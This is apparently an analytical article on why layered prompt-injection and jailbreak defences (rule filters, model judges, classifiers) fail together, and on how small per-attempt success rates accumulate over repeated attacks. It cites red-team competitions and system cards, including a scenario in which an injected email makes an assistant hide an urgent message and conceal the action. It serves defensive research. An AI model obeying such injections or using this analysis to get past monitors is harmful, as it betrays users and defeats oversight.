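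Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor. Their instructors told them not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of inputs, but on some inputs eight versions failed at once. If all 27 had failed independently on 1% of inputs, a higher rate than any of them had, the chance of eight failing together even once in the million tests would have been only about 1 in 5,000.

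When asked which parts of the problem gave them the most trouble, the programmers gave similar answers, which fits the idea that some inputs are hard for everyone. The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. Some proponents of N-version programming criticised it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements.

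Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions came from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each version to come from a different development method, so that an input could be hard for one method and easy for another. They showed that diverse methods reduce the chance of simultaneous failure. The covariance between the two difficulties replaces the variance of one, and a covariance can be small or even negative. Suppose the second detector in the example missed 18% of the attacks that were easy for the first and 2% of those that were hard for it. Each detector would still miss 10% of attacks overall, but both would miss only 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.36%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

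Improving the versions can reduce this benefit. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If two teams fix the same easily found faults, their programs then fail mainly on the same difficult inputs.

### Rules and model judges on the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often action checks built in different ways missed the same dangerous actions. The study used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of them labelled as ones a check should block. One check was a set of 174 text patterns of the kind a rule layer might use to recognise destructive commands. The other four used GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus as judges. All five checks received the same actions, and no attacker adapted the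 actions to get past them.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | ρ, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 0.43 |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | −0.02 |

Opus missed 59 dangerous actions. Haiku also missed 29 of those, while the rules missed only seven, even though the rules were slightly less accurate overall. Adding Haiku still halved the number of dangerous actions that got through, but the product rule predicts a much larger reduction. If the email assistant's two detectors had a correlation of 0.43, its p would be about 1% instead of 0.2%.

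Yang expresses the overlap as a number of equivalent independent layers. The measure starts from the joint miss rate and asks how many independent layers, each with a typical miss rate for the stack, would produce it:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, which for two layers is √(m₁m₂). For the pairs in the table,

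Haiku and Opus: n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) = −2.96 / −2.25 ≈ 1.3

Rules and Opus: n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = −4.38 / −2.13 ≈ 2.1

The two judges are therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules with a judge are equivalent to about two. A value above two means both layers missed slightly fewer of the same attacks than independence predicts, but with only seven joint misses, the difference could easily be due to chance.

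The measure n can overstate the benefit of adding a layer when the miss rates differ. Suppose one layer misses 10% of attacks, and another misses 50%, including all of that 10%. The weaker layer adds nothing, yet n is 1.54. Yang therefore reports the minimum possible n for each stack next to its result. The measure also doesn't indicate what share of attacks a stack stops. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks have n = 2 but still let a quarter through.

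The results also depend on whether escalations count as catches. A check could escalate an action to human review instead of blocking it, and GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if they do count, as in the table above, and 9.8% if they don't. Under the stricter count, pairs of judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 independent layers, and the rules with one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09. All four judges together were worth only 1.65.

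Pairing judges from different vendors helped little. Yang added a DeepSeek judge on two of the three collections of actions. Under the stricter count, pairing it with another judge was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as pairing two Claude models. Pairing it with the rules was worth 1.83 layers.

### Accuracy and added protection

A layer's accuracy on its own did not predict how much it added. For each possible group of three judges, Yang counted the dangerous actions that the group missed but a further layer caught. The totals below use the stricter count and combine all four groups, so they can include the same action more than once.

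| Layer added to three judges | Miss rate alone | Additional catches |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with an extra pack for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the fourth judge had nearly the same miss rate, but the rules added almost four times as many catches. If escalations count as catches, the gap narrows to 31 for the rules and 21 for the fourth judge, and eight of the judge's 21 were requests for human review.

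The cloud pack lowered the rules' miss rate by a fifth but added nothing to the stack, because a group of three judges had missed none of the actions it newly caught. On the collection where the pack had most of its effect, all four judges had already caught every one of those actions. The improvement came on cases that were easy for the other layers, which resembles the trade-off in debugging. One rule pack is a small sample, but it shows that a layer's score can improve without making the stack safer.

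The 2.1 figure may not be reliable. Yang tried to show that the rules and judges were independent, but had too little data for three of the four pairs and got an inconclusive result for the fourth. The rules and the test actions also came from Yang's own project. Developers had tuned the rules on 300 of the actions and added rules after finding gaps with another 630. The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions among the remaining 189, which covered cloud services and other areas outside the default rules. Even a fully independent layer with that miss rate would let through about half of the attacks that the other layer misses.

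The results were also less favourable on RedCode-Exec, another team's benchmark. Yang ran the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 of its risky code snippets, and every check missed most of them. On a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (independence), pairings of the rules with a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, and pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. The rules still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with each other, but the rules were far from independent of the judges.

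That ordering was more stable than the individual miss rates. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, whereas the older Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21 in a repeat of the test. The rules' misses were still close to independent of the judges' misses, and the judges' misses still overlapped with each other. If a company replaces one judge with a newer version, that judge's miss rate will probably change, but its overlap with other judges will probably remain.

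### Separate and assembled safeguards

Yang's joint miss rates come from fixed actions, but *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safeguards against an attacker who adapts to them. The tests used jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weights model, so the results may not carry over to prompt injection. The safeguards were two text filters, two classifiers that read the model's internal states, a separate guard model, a prompt that encourages refusal, and an aggregator that answers several altered copies of a request and returns a response from the majority.

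The study separates three quantities that people often treat as one. The first is how often two safeguards are vulnerable on the same harmful requests when an attacker works against each separately. The second is how often both fail on exactly the same prompt, which the correlation formula describes. The third, which matters most to an operator, is how often an attacker gets past the full stack of safeguards.

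Alotaibi and colleagues attacked each safeguard separately on 100 harmful requests. Excluding the guard model, the correlations in attack success between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack against the model with no safeguards had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that baseline by more than 0.03, which is well within the baseline's variation between runs. The attacks largely succeeded on the same requests.

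Request difficulty explained much of the correlation. Controlling for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171, or by 71%. In a statistical model that estimated each request's difficulty, difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation. On Llama-2, which refuses harmful requests much more often, the comparable reduction was only 34%.

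Two detectors' failures can correlate because neither detector blocks anything, rather than because they share a blind spot. On the same 800 test prompts, one text filter and one internal-state classifier had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any prompt, so both gave the same results as having no safeguard. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they also run the prompts without safeguards.

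Alotaibi and colleagues estimated the attack success rate against the full stack as the share of requests on which the attacker had defeated every safeguard individually. They then compared this estimate with the measured rate.

| Stack | Composed estimate | Measured success rate | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
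| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| The same six on Llama-2 | 1% | 6% | 5% |

The composed estimate of the stack's failure rate counts the requests on which all the safeguards actually failed, so it does not assume that they fail independently. Even so, it was too low wherever there was enough data to tell. For the six safeguards on Vicuna, it implied an improvement of about 17 percentage points over the best single safeguard, but the assembled stack improved on that safeguard by about seven.

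Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the gap to safeguards interacting once assembled. The correlation formula suggests another contribution. The attack succeeded on 74% of requests against the undefended model, and separate runs had a correlation of 0.62, so two runs both succeed on about

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

or 67% of requests. Composing two runs with no safeguards in place would thus appear to reduce attack success from 74% to 67%. The composed estimates for three of the four pairs that the researchers tested were between 65% and 67%. Much of the apparent protection from these pairs may simply be the attacker's bad luck in one run or the other.

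False refusals provide clearer evidence of interaction, because nobody was searching for harmless prompts that the stack would refuse. Of 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard when the researchers tested the safeguards separately. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The refusal prompt and the aggregator both change what the model generates, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The other safeguards then inspect the altered text.

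Without such interactions, correlation reduces false alarms. If either detector can block, the combined false-alarm rate is f₁ + f₂ minus the share of harmless inputs that both flag. With a correlation of 0.2 between false alarms, the email assistant's combined rate would be 1.79%, compared with 1.99% under independence. The seven safeguards showed the same effect when tested separately. Their combined refusal rate was 60%, whereas independence would have given 81%. When the safeguards were assembled, however, the rate rose above 81%.

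### Disagreements between the studies

Yang recommends choosing layers that work in different ways and then measuring the whole stack. Alotaibi and colleagues agree about measuring the whole stack, but found that correlations between pairs of safeguards gave little guidance on which ones to combine. The two results are compatible because the studies tested different kinds of safeguards. Yang compared a set of hand-written rules with language-model judges, and every judge caught most dangerous actions in the main test. Alotaibi and colleagues' jailbreak study had only one language-model classifier, no rules on actions, and several safeguards that barely intervened.

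The studies differ on how much of the overlap to attribute to difficulty. Yang estimated an action's difficulty from how many other checks missed it, and found that difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses among judges. The share depended on whether those other checks included the rules and on how Yang counted escalations. The jailbreak study's figures range from 34% to 83%, depending on the method and the protected model. Neither study can determine what causes the rest. It could come from similar training, a weakness common to language models, or differences in difficulty that the measurements didn't capture.

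The choice of replacement depends on why the judges miss the same attacks. If they learned from similar data, a judge trained differently could catch more of what they miss. If the attacks are hard for any detector that reads the same text, a layer that uses other information, such as a fixed list of permitted recipients, may work better. DeepSeek's overlap with the other judges fits either explanation, because models from different vendors may still have similar training.

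Yang also says the judges' correlations are similar in size to those in an earlier version of the jailbreak study, which ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. The revised version weakens that comparison because it includes a baseline correlation of 0.62 between attacks on an undefended model, so correlations of that size may not come from the safeguards.

The strong layers and stacks that an operator would most want to use are the hardest to assess, because they fail so rarely. Vicuna's guard model blocked nearly everything in the main test, and its correlations with the other safeguards were close to zero only because it had so few failures to compare. Yang's full stack of rules and four judges missed only two of the 560 dangerous actions, too few for a useful estimate of n.

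Neither study measured correlation for prompt injections from an attacker who adapts to the stack. Under a different attack method, the guard model's miss rate rose from 3% to 19%, which would also change any correlation calculated from its misses. Alotaibi and colleagues point out that the reliability models reviewed in *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) assume a fixed, though possibly unknown, mix of inputs. An attacker can choose the mix and has good reason to concentrate on the attacks that all the layers miss.

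## How a small success rate accumulates over repeated attempts

The email assistant's detection layers together stop 99.8% of injections if they miss attacks independently. An outsider whose first email fails can send a hundred more.

### The accumulation formula

The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is easiest to find from the chance that they all fail. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that one attempt's outcome says nothing about the next, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

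success within n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For the email assistant, 0.998^100 is 0.819, so an outsider who sends 100 injections has an 18.1% chance of at least one success. With 1,000 injections the chance is 86.5%.

The formula assumes that p stays constant and that attempts are independent. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) state the same conditions in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* and warn that the formula may not describe attackers who adapt. Measured results fall both above and below the formula's predictions, but it gives a baseline for comparison.

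Independence between layers affects only p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and is separate from independence between attempts. If the two detectors' misses have a correlation of 0.2, p is 0.56%, and the chance of at least one success rises to 43% within 100 attempts and 99.6% within 1,000.

The table gives the chance of at least one success for several stop rates (the share of attempts that fail, 1 − p).

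| Stop rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99.8% (email assistant) | 2.0% | 18.1% | 86.5% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

Each additional nine in the stop rate lets the stack face about ten times as many attempts at the same risk. A stack that stops 99.99% of attempts has nearly the same chance of letting at least one through in 10,000 attempts as a stack that stops 99% has in 100.

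### A shortcut for small risks

When np is well below 1, the formula is close to

success within n attempts ≈ np

because multiplying out (1 − p)^n gives 1 − np plus terms that are tiny when np is small. At np = 0.1 the shortcut gives 10%, and the exact figure is about 9.5%. At np = 0.2, which is the email assistant's value after 100 attempts, it gives 20% instead of 18.1%. At 1,000 attempts np is 2, which can't be a probability. For larger values, 1 − e^(−np) is a good approximation as long as p itself is small.

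The shortcut np never underestimates the risk of at least one success, because it counts a series with two successes twice. This is true even when attempts aren't independent, so np is a safe upper limit if the operator knows p but little about how attempts affect each other.

*LaCache* (2026) applies the same formula to a different attack, on caches that reuse a stored answer when a new query resembles an old one. Each planted entry had about a 0.42% chance of getting past the cache's checks, so the formula predicts a 19.02% chance that at least one of 50 entries gets through. A simulation of 20,000 trials gave 19.01%. The simulation drew entries at random from a fixed pool, which made the attempts independent, so the close match confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence about real attackers.

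The value of np also determines how much an extra layer helps. Halving the email assistant's p to 0.1% with a third detector nearly halves the risk over 100 attempts, from 18.1% to 9.5%. Over 1,000 attempts, it reduces the risk only from 86.5% to 63.2%, because an attacker with that many tries will probably succeed anyway.

### The number of attempts before a success

Let T be the mean number of attempts up to and including the first success. The attacker has to make one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves them where they started. Therefore

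T = 1 + (1 − p)T, which gives T = 1/p

For the email assistant, T is 500. The median, the point by which half of all attackers would have succeeded, comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to one half:

median = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ 0.69/p

The median is about 347 attempts, lower than the mean of 500 because a few attackers have very long runs of failures. One attacker in ten would succeed within 53 attempts, and one in ten would still have failed after 1,150. An operator who treats the average of 500 as a safety margin would be wrong about most attackers, because 63% of them succeed within 500 attempts.

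*LLMail-Inject* (2025) counted attempts in a competition to attack a simulated email assistant. Teams that eventually succeeded first failed an average of 89 times against a text classifier, 159 times against TaskTracker (a detector that reads the model's internal states) and 506 times against a language-model judge. These averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they make the detectors look easier to beat than they were. For the text classifier, the spread was several times the mean. The two would be nearly equal if every attempt had the same probability p of success.

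The wait for a successful attack can also be measured in hours. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalls the company's first public attack competition, in 2024. He says participants broke the weakest chatbots within minutes. The strongest took many hours of attempts, but skilled participants could usually break those too within about a day.

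### One decision and a series of decisions

Even if a detection stack stops 99.8% of attacks, a single successful injection can send a company's confidential mail to a stranger, and having blocked the other attacks doesn't undo the leak. The same error rate would be acceptable in many other kinds of software. If a spam filter lets through two junk messages in a thousand, its user only has to delete them.

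A detector can usually be correct on a single attempt and still fail to protect the company over a series of them, because the attacker needs only one success and can stop as soon as it comes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that the detector stops all n attempts is (1 − p)^n, which falls with each new attempt.

Testing a request only once can mislead. In jailbreak experiments, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weights model. When the model answered each request once, none of the answers counted as a successful attack. When it answered each request 100 times, a language-model evaluator found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A cruder method, which only looked for refusal phrases, counted all 50 as successes.

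Some of those answers were incoherent or had nothing to do with the request. An evaluator's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. If it wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, it will report at least one success for 63% of requests after 100 answers each, even if every answer is harmless.

A long series of attempts can also end without a success. In the email-assistant challenge that Willison (2026) discussed, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts against an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them failed. If each attempt had a 0.2% chance of success, the probability of 6,000 failures would be below 1 in 100,000, so the assistant almost certainly resisted those attempts better than the stack in the running example would have. At 0.01% per attempt, however, the probability would be 55%, so we can't tell from the challenge whether the rate was 0.01% or zero.

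### The 2026 competition on indirect injection

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger set of attempts, from a three-week public competition that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In total, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded, including at least one against every model.

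The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The injection has to make the assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attack counted as a success only if it caused the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also kept the agent's reply from revealing it. An attempt was a single exchange with a model, whether or not the participant submitted it for judging.

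The table applies the accumulation formula to some of the measured rates.

| Model | Success rate per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 12% | 73% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 39% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% |

The last two columns describe attempts drawn at random from the whole competition. An attacker with a particular goal could do much better or worse, since participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds but Opus 4.5 in only 13.

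For each model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes this as "no sign of a plateau". A constant average success rate would produce this pattern, although the curves for several models steepened when participants found and reused a template that worked widely.

These rates are obedience rates, as defined for the email assistant. The organisers asked vendors to switch off their filters, so an injection only had to get past the model. Participants could also read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real outsider usually wouldn't. Both conditions make the rates higher than they would be against a deployed stack. The concealment requirement makes them lower, because it excludes harmful actions that the user later notices. With those included,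 Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the target action in about 16% of attempts, almost twice its official rate. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in between 1% and 3% of attempts.

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the American institute CAISI's own account, also emphasises how widely the models differed. Reporting only that all 13 failed can hide that difference, because with thousands of attempts per model, even a model with an attack success rate of 0.1% would almost certainly have failed at least once.

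Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker that covers newer models and reports success rates within 15 attacks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, these range from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5% per attempt in the competition becomes 7.2% within 15 attempts, which is higher than Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3%. The comparison is rough because the attacks differed. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the measure as covering 15 different attacks, which may not behave like 15 tries by one attacker.

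### Three meanings of n

The same formula can describe one attacker retrying, one injection reaching many people, or one agent reading many documents, but each case needs its own value of p and its own statement of risk.

When one attacker keeps trying against one target, n is the number of attempts the attacker can make before giving up or losing access. The useful figure is the chance of at least one success in n attempts, because the first success causes most of the damage. If the outsider wants one confidential file and can send 100 emails, the chance that at least one email succeeds is 18.1%.

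An attacker can also put one injection where many users' agents will read it, for instance on a popular web page. Suppose it reaches N = 10,000 users of the same email assistant. The chance of at least one breach is above 99.9%, but this doesn't tell the vendor whether to expect one victim or thousands. The expected number of breaches does:

expected breaches = Np = 10,000 × 0.002 = 20

The expected number of breaches is 20 whether or not the users' outcomes are independent, but the likely range differs. If the outcomes are independent, the number of breaches will usually be between about 11 and 29. At the other extreme, the injection might have a 0.2% chance of working on everyone and otherwise work on no one, so the number would be either 10,000 or zero. Users of one assistant share the same model and detectors, so the vendor should also plan for an outcome far above the average.

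The average success rate probably understates the risk in this case as well. An attacker can buy the assistant, try many injections privately and publish only one that works. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the competition's successful attacks, and those that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model worked on the same model at least half the time. If an injection got past the whole email assistant that often, the expected number of breaches would be 5,000 or more. Switching to another model may not help much. The 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models in the competition.

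In the third case, one agent reads a stream of documents, and only the hostile ones count as attempts. Dziemian argues that a 0.5% success rate is serious because an agent may process thousands of external inputs a day. If an agent read 1,000 inputs a day and all of them were hostile, the chance of at least one breach within a day would be 99.3%. If only one of the 1,000 were hostile, the chance would be 0.5% a day and about 84% over a year.

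*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models such a stream by giving each input a fixed probability of being hostile. If that probability is a, and hostile inputs succeed independently at rate p, then

chance of a breach within N inputs = 1 − (1 − ap)^N

An operator can estimate *N* from its own traffic but can only guess at *a*, since it doesn't know how many injections its detectors missed. The risk is usually clearer when stated over a period of time. The company in the running example receives ten injections a day, or 300 in a 30-day month, which gives it a 45% chance of at least one breach that month. Over a year, it should expect about seven breaches. A vendor supplying the same assistant to 1,000 such companies should expect about 7,300 breaches a year in total.

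## Why measured results depart from the formula

The accumulation formula assumes that each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, however many have already failed. Without that assumption, the exact chance of at least one success is

success within n attempts = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the first attempt's chance of success, p₂ is the second's given that the first failed, and so on. If these chances fall as failures accumulate, attackers succeed less often than the formula predicts. If they rise, attackers succeed more often.

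### Developers' published figures

Most developers publish little data that could test the formula. VentureBeat singles out Anthropic for breaking down its prompt-injection results by type of environment. Anthropic also reports results for different numbers of attempts. These results appear in its system cards, the testing reports that accompany each new model.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, describes a test in which Gray Swan used attacks from an earlier public competition, keeping those that had worked against several models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. At 4.7% per attempt, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

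The formula also predicts too high a success rate against Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in tests where the model operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% within 200 with Anthropic's safeguards switched on. Given the 17.8% rate, the formula predicts 79% within eight attempts. In a coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

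Anthropic has since moved to a newer Gray Swan benchmark that contains only indirect injections. Its card for Opus 5 (July 2026) reports results on 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and its card for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports results on 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

| Model and test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
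| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, September 2026 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The measured figure is lower than the formula's in every row. Rounding could account for some of the smallest gaps. For example, Fable 5.1's true rate per attempt could be as low as 0.05%, and the formula would then give only 0.7% within 15 attempts. But rounding can't explain the gaps for GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6.

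Opus 5's attack success rate doubled between July and September, although the model was the same. Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks, and the September tests ran with classifiers that pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8. The rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

Other developers' models did worse on the same benchmark. In July, the best was Meta's Muse Spark, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts, while two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 were at 30.4% and 43.9%. In September, the best was Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic is comparing its own products with competitors', and it doesn't know which safeguards the competitors had switched on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, its September release, describes that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test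 it reports.

### Attempts and scenarios

Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan that searches for injections and improves with training. In the July coding tests, Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in total. The attempt-level success rate is the share of those 8,000 attempts that succeeded, and the scenario-level rate is the share of the 40 scenarios with at least one success. The scenario-level rate is therefore the measured rate of success within 200 attempts.

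The card for Opus 4.5 labels its columns "1 attempt" and "200 attempts", but the first column must be an average over many more attempts than one per scenario. One of its entries for computer use is 0.71%. The scenario-level percentages in that test are all multiples of one fourteenth, so the test probably had 14 scenarios. With one attempt at each, a single success would already give a rate of 7.1%.

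The table compares the two rates for models with extended thinking, which means they reason before they act. Probes are Anthropic's detectors for injections in tool results.

| Model and test | Attempts that succeeded | Formula, within 200 attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 45% | 10% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | over 99.9% | 57.5% (23 of 40) |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40) |
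| Opus 5, coding, with probes | 0.18% | 30% | 10% (4 of 40) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 66% | 7.1% (1 of 14) |

The last row is the clearest example. Shade made 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 in the computer-use test and succeeded in 15 of them, or 0.54%. All 15 successes came from one scenario, where Shade succeeded in 7.5% of its 200 attempts. It failed in every attempt at the other 13 scenarios, so the 0.54% average doesn't match the success rate in any of the 14.

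### Why differences between targets flatten the curve

Suppose an attacker faces one of two systems, chosen at random. Each attempt has a 10% chance of success against one system and no chance against the other, so the average success rate is 5%. From that average, the formula predicts a 40% chance of success within 10 attempts and a 99.4% chance within 100. The actual chances are 33% and 50%, because half of the time the attacker faces the system that no attempt can beat.

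The chance of success also falls with each failed attempt whenever targets differ, even if each target has its own constant rate. Each failure makes it more likely that the attacker is facing one of the harder targets. The formula is correct for the first attempt but too high for any longer series. The same effect makes a second detector less useful when the first has already removed the easy attacks.

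Differences between targets have this effect because the attacker keeps facing the same target. But differences between attacks don't if the attacker picks a new attack at random each time, because the average chance of success is then the same on every attempt.

A model with just two groups of scenarios reproduces Opus 4.5's results almost exactly. Suppose that 63% of scenarios fall to 7.5% of attempts, and that the other 37% never fall:

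within 1 attempt: 0.63 × 0.075 = 4.7%

within 10 attempts: 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^10) = 34%

within 100 attempts: 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^100) = 63%

In this model, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 4.7% at the start, 3.3% after ten failures and 0.25% after fifty. By then, almost all the remaining scenarios are ones where no attempt can succeed.

Three measurements aren't enough to prove that the scenarios divide this way. The model has two adjustable numbers, so only one of the three measurements tests it. Other divisions fit just as well. If attempts succeeded 11% of the time in 20% of scenarios, 5.8% of the time in another 43%, and never in the rest, the predictions would be 4.7%, 33% and 63%.

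The measurements also do not show that any scenario is immune. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeded against the hardest 37% of scenarios, the overall success rate within 100 attempts would rise by less than half a percentage point, too little to notice. Within 10,000 attempts, however, it would be 86%, compared with 63% if those scenarios were immune.

The flattening is also less reassuring for an individual operator than it looks, because the 63% is an average over many scenarios and an operator runs a particular system. If that system resembles the vulnerable group, an attacker succeeds 54% of the time within 10 attempts and almost always within 100, as the simple formula predicts for a success rate of 7.5% per attempt.

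### The beta-binomial model

Real targets are unlikely to fall into two neat groups. A more general approach is to let each target have its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1, with two parameters, α and β, that set its average and its spread. Combined with repeated independent attempts at each target, it gives the beta-binomial model. Its average success rate on a first attempt is

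p₁ = α / (α + β)

and after i failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

α / (α + β + i)

Each failure adds one to the denominator, so the chance keeps falling but never reaches zero. Putting these chances into the exact formula gives

success within n attempts = 1 − [β / (α + β)] × [(β + 1) / (α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + n − 1) / (α + β + n − 1)]

If α + β is very large, adding i makes little difference, so the result is close to the simple formula. A small α + β means targets vary widely and the curve flattens early.

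For Opus 4.5, the beta-binomial model with α = 0.367 and β = 7.43 matches the measured rates at 1 and 100 attempts. At 10 attempts it gives 27.5%, while the measured rate is 33.6%, so the two-group model fits these data better. At 1,000 attempts, the beta-binomial model predicts 84% and the two-group model still predicts 63%. An operator who wants to know the risk at 1,000 attempts has to test close to that many, because an estimate from far fewer would depend heavily on the choice of model.

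### Submissions before a first success

The number of failures before a first success provides another test of a constant rate. If every attempt succeeded with probability p, that number would have

mean = (1 − p) / p

standard deviation = √(1 − p) / p

For small p, the two are almost equal. *LLMail-Inject* reports both for the teams that eventually succeeded in its email-assistant competition.

| Detector | Mean failures before first success | Standard deviation | Ratio |
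|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 | 426 | 4.8 |
| TaskTracker | 159 | 519 | 3.3 |
| Language-model judge | 506 | 948 | 1.9 |

For the standard deviation to be 4.8 times the mean, teams must have very unequal chances of getting past the classifier. For example, if 95% of teams needed 20 failures on average and the other 5% needed 1,400, the mean would be 89 and the standard deviation about 435. Most teams would get past the classifier after far fewer than 89 failures.

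The spread is partly due to combining results from four levels of the competition and two language models, and partly due to differences in skill between teams. Teams also reused strategies from one task on the next, so their first success could take hundreds of submissions and later ones only a few. For the text classifier on the fourth level alone, the standard deviation was 74 and the mean 55, much closer to what a constant rate would give.

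Many teams never succeeded. On the fourth level, where the injection had to make GPT-4o-mini send out a confidential figure, 60% of the teams that tried got past the text classifier, 32% got past the judge and 17% got past all the defences combined. Some of the teams that failed may have given up early. In a second round with improved defences, no team got past all the defences protecting GPT-4o-mini.

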